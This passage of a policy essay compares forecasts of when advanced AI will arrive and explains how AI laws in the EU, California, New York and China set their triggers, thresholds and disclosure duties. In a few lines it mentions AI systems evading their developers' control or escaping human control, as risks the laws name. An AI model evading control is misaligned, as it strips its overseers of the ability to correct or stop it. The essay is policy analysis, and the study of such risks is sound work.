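The shortest prominent forecasts concern a single profession, AI research. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes detailed AI forecasts, updated its dates on 10 November 2026. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the "superhuman AI researcher" milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All of the contributors now think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

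Their main reason was METR's October estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. They calculated from it that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Even their most aggressive model had given that figure less than a 4% chance for November. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7, their main model's new median was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

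Most of these methods start from the same few months of unusually fast progress, so they are less independent than their number suggests. One extends a trend in how much people say AI speeds up their work. Lifland and colleagues warn that such reports may be too optimistic, as those of METR's programmers were in 2025. Lifland and colleagues' milestone is also hard to check, because it depends on a choice that no company has to make.

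The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, asked its panel about a milestone that covers every mainly non-physical profession. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results. To meet the milestone, a commercially available system would have to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every such profession, on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half the panel would also have to agree that such a system existed.

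The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with very good records in forecasting contests, also gave 80% and expected it in 2047. People often overlook that these dates assume it happens before 2100. Half of the experts' 80% falls by 2050, which makes only a 40% chance by then. Experts put three-quarters of the 80% before 2065, so their unconditional forecast would reach 50% in about 2057.

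The panel's vote makes a definition that is otherwise about ability and cost depend partly on impressions. An earlier tournament by the same institute relied on impressions much more, because its AGI question depended on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI existed (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) also criticizes an earlier question from the panel, arguing that even the slowest of its three scenarios for 2030 was close to AGI. Respondents who expected less progress had no good option. The 2050 question doesn't have this problem, since respondents could give any year or a low probability.

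| What has to happen | Forecasters | Date of forecast | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 | 2047 |
| Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 | 2116 |
| Four "weakly general" conditions | Metaculus users | October 2026 | September 2027 |
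| Four "general" conditions, including a robot | Metaculus users | December 2026 | April 2030 |
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | Experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | 2030 |
| AI beats strong professionals in every non-physical occupation | Experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI replaces the best human AI researchers | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

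### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

The clearest evidence for the effect of definitions comes from people who answer more than one question. The institute's experts expected AI to do eight-hour software tasks fairly reliably by 2030, and to beat strong professionals in every non-physical occupation 20 years later. These forecasts are consistent because software is one kind of work and the AGI question covers all non-physical work. A newspaper could truthfully report either date as the experts' forecast for "advanced AI".

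Most of the gap between the AI Futures Project and the institute's panel, though, comes from different expectations about AI rather than different definitions. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat *top* experts at virtually all tasks and automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That standard of skill is higher than the panel's 90th percentile. The panel's conditions on price, sale and agreement could add a delay, but even if such a system arrived at the end of 2027 and took five more years to meet them, it would do so in 2032. The median expert gave only a 25% chance of reaching the panel's milestone before 2039, assuming it is ever reached.

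Part of the remaining gap may be due to timing. The panel answered about six months before METR's estimate changed Lifland and colleagues' minds, and might give earlier dates today. The two forecasts also treat a slowdown differently. Someone who thinks an event has a 50% chance if AI development continues freely, and sees a one-in-three chance of a slowdown that would rule it out, should give the event about a 33% chance overall.

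The remaining disagreement is empirical. Lifland and colleagues expect AI systems that do AI research to speed up the development of better AI, which would then spread quickly to other occupations. A sceptic can accept that AI will soon do most AI research and still expect many occupations to take longer to automate, because they depend on knowledge nobody has written down or because computing power limits experiments.

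People disagree even when they forecast the same milestone. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz uses the AI Futures Project's definition of a superhuman AI researcher and puts the chance of one arriving in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it had arrived by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz had read the same METR report as Lifland and colleagues. Sarma and colleagues also found that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

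Forecasts on narrower questions are easier to check. METR measures the length of software tasks, in hours of expert work, that a model can complete 80% of the time. When the panel opened in April, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the panel was still answering, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3.1 hours.

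## How the choice of definition changes law and policy

Bad wording in a forecast's resolution criterion spoils the forecast, but in a legal trigger (the condition that brings a duty into force) it can put the wrong company under supervision or leave a dangerous system unsupervised.

Governments have to decide when a system is powerful enough to need oversight, and they also have to protect people from systems that seem more human than they are. One measure is unlikely to suit both jobs. Gubrud's factory-running machine would need oversight, though people wouldn't become attached to it. ELIZA needed no safety testing, but its users may have deserved a reminder that they were typing to a program.

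### Triggers for oversight

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI", which means AI that can serve a variety of purposes, not AGI. An ordinary chatbot built on a large language model counts. Developers have extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk". A model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* (text as amended in July 2026). Officials compare the model with other models, not with people, so they don't have to decide whether it is AGI.

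The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. The Llama 3.1 model in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion, or about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold.

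The computing power ("compute") used to train a model is a crude measure of its ability, but it has two advantages. First, it doesn't depend on how the model comes across in conversation. The persona prompt that made Llama more convincing in Turing tests didn't change its training compute. Second, compute is known early, because a company has to plan and pay for it, while ability tests and user counts can't be used until the model exists. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives developers two weeks to notify the Commission once a model crosses the threshold, or once they know that it will. It also lets them argue that the model doesn't deserve the classification.

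The main weakness is that the relation between compute and ability keeps changing. Suppose, with invented figures, that better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A model that took 4 × 10^25 operations to train in 2023 could then be matched in 2026 with 5 × 10^24, which is below the EU's line. Companies are also spending more on training, so models far less able than the best ones cross the line. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The July text still sets the line at 10^25.

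Training compute also doesn't reflect changes made after training, such as the change of settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. Sarma and colleagues add that companies may design models to stay just under a threshold, and that outsiders often can't verify compute figures. They recommend using compute only to supplement other measures.

The Commission can also classify a model that is under the threshold. The criteria in Annex XIII of the original Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, include parameters, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, the tools the model can use and the number of registered users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. This criterion measures adoption, although the law is about capability, and officials only have to take it into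 account.

California's and New York's AI laws use both compute and company size as criteria. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025)). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027 (Davis Polk's *New York joins California* (2026)).

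| Law | Trigger | Extra duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | Commission can also designate a model | The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Developer's revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | In force since 1 January 2026 |
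| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Same revenue threshold as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

By the rough count above, Llama 3.1 is over the European line and well under the American ones.

New York's second test originally required that the computing for a model cost more than $100 million (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). The legislature replaced this with California's revenue rule, so the test now applies to the company rather than the model. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, so a first violation can now cost a company $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Revenue is a sensible guide to whether a company can afford a compliance department, but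 a poor guide to danger, since a well-funded start-up with no product could train a stronger model than a rival with a billion dollars in sales.

*California SB 53* (2025) takes ability into account at a later step. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), such incidents include a model evading its developer's control, certain cyberattacks, and expert-level help with biological or other weapons. The law requires large developers to set their own thresholds for these risks and to publish how they define and assess them.

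### Laws that name AGI or superintelligence

None of these three laws uses AGI as a trigger. An American defence act does mention AGI, without defining it, but only requires officials to plan.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines "artificial superintelligence" as a system that can work autonomously for long stretches towards broad goals, matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, and can potentially modify itself in ways that could escape human control. Many researchers would call a system that matches people across most domains AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses "superintelligence" only for AI that is "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". A system slightly better than people at most things could therefore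 be a superintelligence under the bill but fall far short of the paper's definition.

The bill used the word mainly where it told officials to plan. Its testing duties depended on whether training compute exceeded 10^26 operations, as in California. Its drafters apparently trusted the term for planning but not for imposing legal duties, which seems right. Sarma and colleagues describe 2024 exercises in which participants role-played the arrival of AGI. Their policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

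### Dangerous abilities instead of AGI

*Superintelligence Strategy* is a national-security paper by Dan Hendrycks, who also led the work on the 100-point definition of AGI; Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. Much of it concerns particular AI abilities rather than the arrival of superintelligence. It warns that AI systems able to do the work of hackers and virologists could let a small group attempt attacks that once required a great power. It recommends that governments track advanced chips, protect models from theft, and give companies incentives to detect malicious use, much as firms that make DNA to order screen for known pathogens.

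None of those measures depends on whether a model is AGI. Companies' safety frameworks take the same approach, and the EU's systemic-risk duties take a similar one. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers that developers must address, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

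In the paper's best-known proposal, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if one state made a bid for sole control of vastly superhuman AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps with cyberattacks at first and strikes on data centres in the end. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think that fear of it could deter such bids. Deterrence requires states to agree, at least roughly, on which projects are intolerable, and they class the definition of "escalation thresholds" as a "wicked" problem, one with no clean solution.

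"AGI" would be a very poor red line for military action, because a government could bomb a data centre over a marketing claim like Jensen Huang's.

A list of dangerous abilities can't cover every danger, and *Superintelligence Strategy* allows for weapons that are "unknown unknowns". Broad measures of progress can help if officials use them to decide when to look harder, without automatically restricting anybody. Sarma and colleagues suggest two such signals: AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI that has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume a slow arrival. Both are far easier to check than "AGI", though the second depends on figures that only the companies have.

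### Rules for systems that seem human

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, explain that this requirement is meant to help people "calibrate their trust" and avoid relying on the system too much.

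This disclosure duty depends on whether a system talks to people and hardly at all on its ability, so it covers a weak chatbot but not a highly capable system that runs a closed factory. The guidelines also exclude rule-based automatic replies, on the ground that they aren't AI. ELIZA would therefore probably be exempt, although the duty is meant to prevent something very like the ELIZA effect.

There is an exception if a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" member of the likely audience would find it obvious that the other party is AI. The law is right to use an impression-based test here, because what matters is what people believe. A company that relied on the exception could run something like a two-party Turing test with its own customers. Jones and Bergen's 2024 results suggest it should be careful, though they had instructed GPT-4 to pass as a person.

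For most services, a single clear notice at the start is probably enough. A line buried in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is the word "assistant" or a technical statement that the service "uses LLMs". The guidelines call for periodic reminders in riskier settings, which include AI companions, health and financial advice, and conversations with children or people in distress. A system must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks or seems confused about it. An AI agent that makes bookings or negotiates for a client must also disclose the client.

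California's SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026, is narrower and stricter. It covers "companion chatbots", defined as AI systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by keeping up a relationship over many conversations. It excludes customer-service bots. If a chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human, the operator must give clear notice that it isn't. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

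China's internet regulator published draft measures in December 2025 for AI services that simulate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. Providers would have to tell users that they were talking to AI, remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over if a user spoke explicitly of suicide. They would also have to watch for signs of dependence, so the user's state of mind would determine some of their duties. A service with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users would need a security assessment.

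User numbers make better sense in this draft than in a rule about dangerous models, because even a single copy of a model that can break into power stations is a serious problem, whereas the harm from a companion app grows with its number of users. An app that makes one user in 10,000 dependent harms ten people if it has 100,000 users and 2,000 if it has 20 million.

### What each mistake costs

Suppose a law required weapons testing for any system that judges couldn't tell from a person. A small company with a convincing companion app might spend its budget checking whether the app could help make nerve gas. The internal OpenAI model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem would face no tests, because it had no chat window for the public. Disclosure rules would make things worse, since a product that admits to being AI whenever someone asks can't pass a Turing test, so the testing requirement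 would apply only to companies that broke those rules.

An adoption-based trigger is flawed in a different way because it takes effect only after the system has spread. California's revenue threshold is based on the previous calendar year. A company that had few sales in 2026, released a very capable model in January 2027 and earned $2 billion from it by December would not count as a "large" developer until January 2028. SB 53's compute threshold would still bring the company under the basic duties from the start, which is a good argument for having both thresholds.

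The legal analysis in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) concludes that the EU's rules may cover models that a company never releases. If so, the rules apply to systems that a count of customers would miss.

A trigger based on measured ability suits oversight best in principle, but the companies control much of the measurement. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks, and that their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ so much that regulators struggle to compare the results. In a hypothetical test, novices complete 40% of the steps in a laboratory task with a model, 30% with an internet connection and 15% with only textbooks. One company could honestly report that the model adds 25 percentage points over textbooks, and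 another that the same model adds 10 over the internet.

GovAI also finds that evaluations less consistently cover trusted-access programmes, in which a company gives selected customers abilities that it withholds from the public. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber abilities through such a programme.

The EU AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that this access isn't enough, because before a company reports any result, it has decided what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and no one requires it to disclose these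 decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. The taxonomy wouldn't stop a company from choosing badly, but it would let a regulator see when two reassuring reports rest on different baselines.

How reliable a trigger must be depends on the response it sets off. If a false alarm costs F, a missed danger costs M, and acting would prevent the harm, officials should act when the probability of danger is greater than F/(F + M). If needless safety paperwork costs $2 million and missing a dangerous model costs $200 million, officials should require the paperwork when the chance of danger is above 2/202, or about 1%, and a crude measure like compute is good enough. If the response is sabotage, and a mistaken attack would do as much damage as the danger itself, the probability must be above 50%. No existing definition of AGI comes close to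 supporting a decision like that.

### The case for tracking perceived mind

How much mind people see in AI has consequences whether or not they are right. Governments therefore have reason to consider these impressions as well as measured ability, and to do more than label chatbots.

The EU's guidelines focus on trust. A disclosure notice may not do much to prevent misplaced trust, since the people who followed bad advice in Colombatto and colleagues' experiment already knew it was supposed to come from ChatGPT. In Chen and colleagues' study, people who watched an explanatory video, which told them far more than a label does, still agreed with most of the AI's self-contradictory answers.

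Dependence is a separate problem, because people can become attached to a chatbot without trusting it on matters of fact. The guidelines acknowledge that users may start to overlook notices, an effect they call "banner blindness", but Sewell Setzer's case suggests a more basic limit. A reminder corrects a false belief, and he doesn't seem to have had one. Rules about session length, how a companion responds when a user tries to leave, or what it does in a crisis don't depend on the user being deceived. SB 243 and the Chinese draft both include some such rules.

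People's moral concern for AI may matter most in the long run. If many voters come to believe wrongly that AI has feelings, they may demand protections for it, and a company could use that sympathy to resist an order to shut a model down. If a future system does have feelings and people don't recognize them, nobody will ask for the protections it ought to have. Neither mistake would show up in a test of ability or a revenue figure. Freire and colleagues' review groups 21 concerns about the risks of anthropomorphism into five categories, from what people believe about AI to how institutions treat it.

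A government could track this cheaply by funding a survey like AIMS that returned to the same people each year. The answers shouldn't trigger restrictions on a model, but they would help to show whether the disclosure rules work, which nobody can know now. SB 243 requires operators to report every year from July 2027 on how often they referred users to crisis services, but not on what users believe about the chatbot. Finding out whether a reminder every three hours changes what 14-year-olds believe will require asking them.
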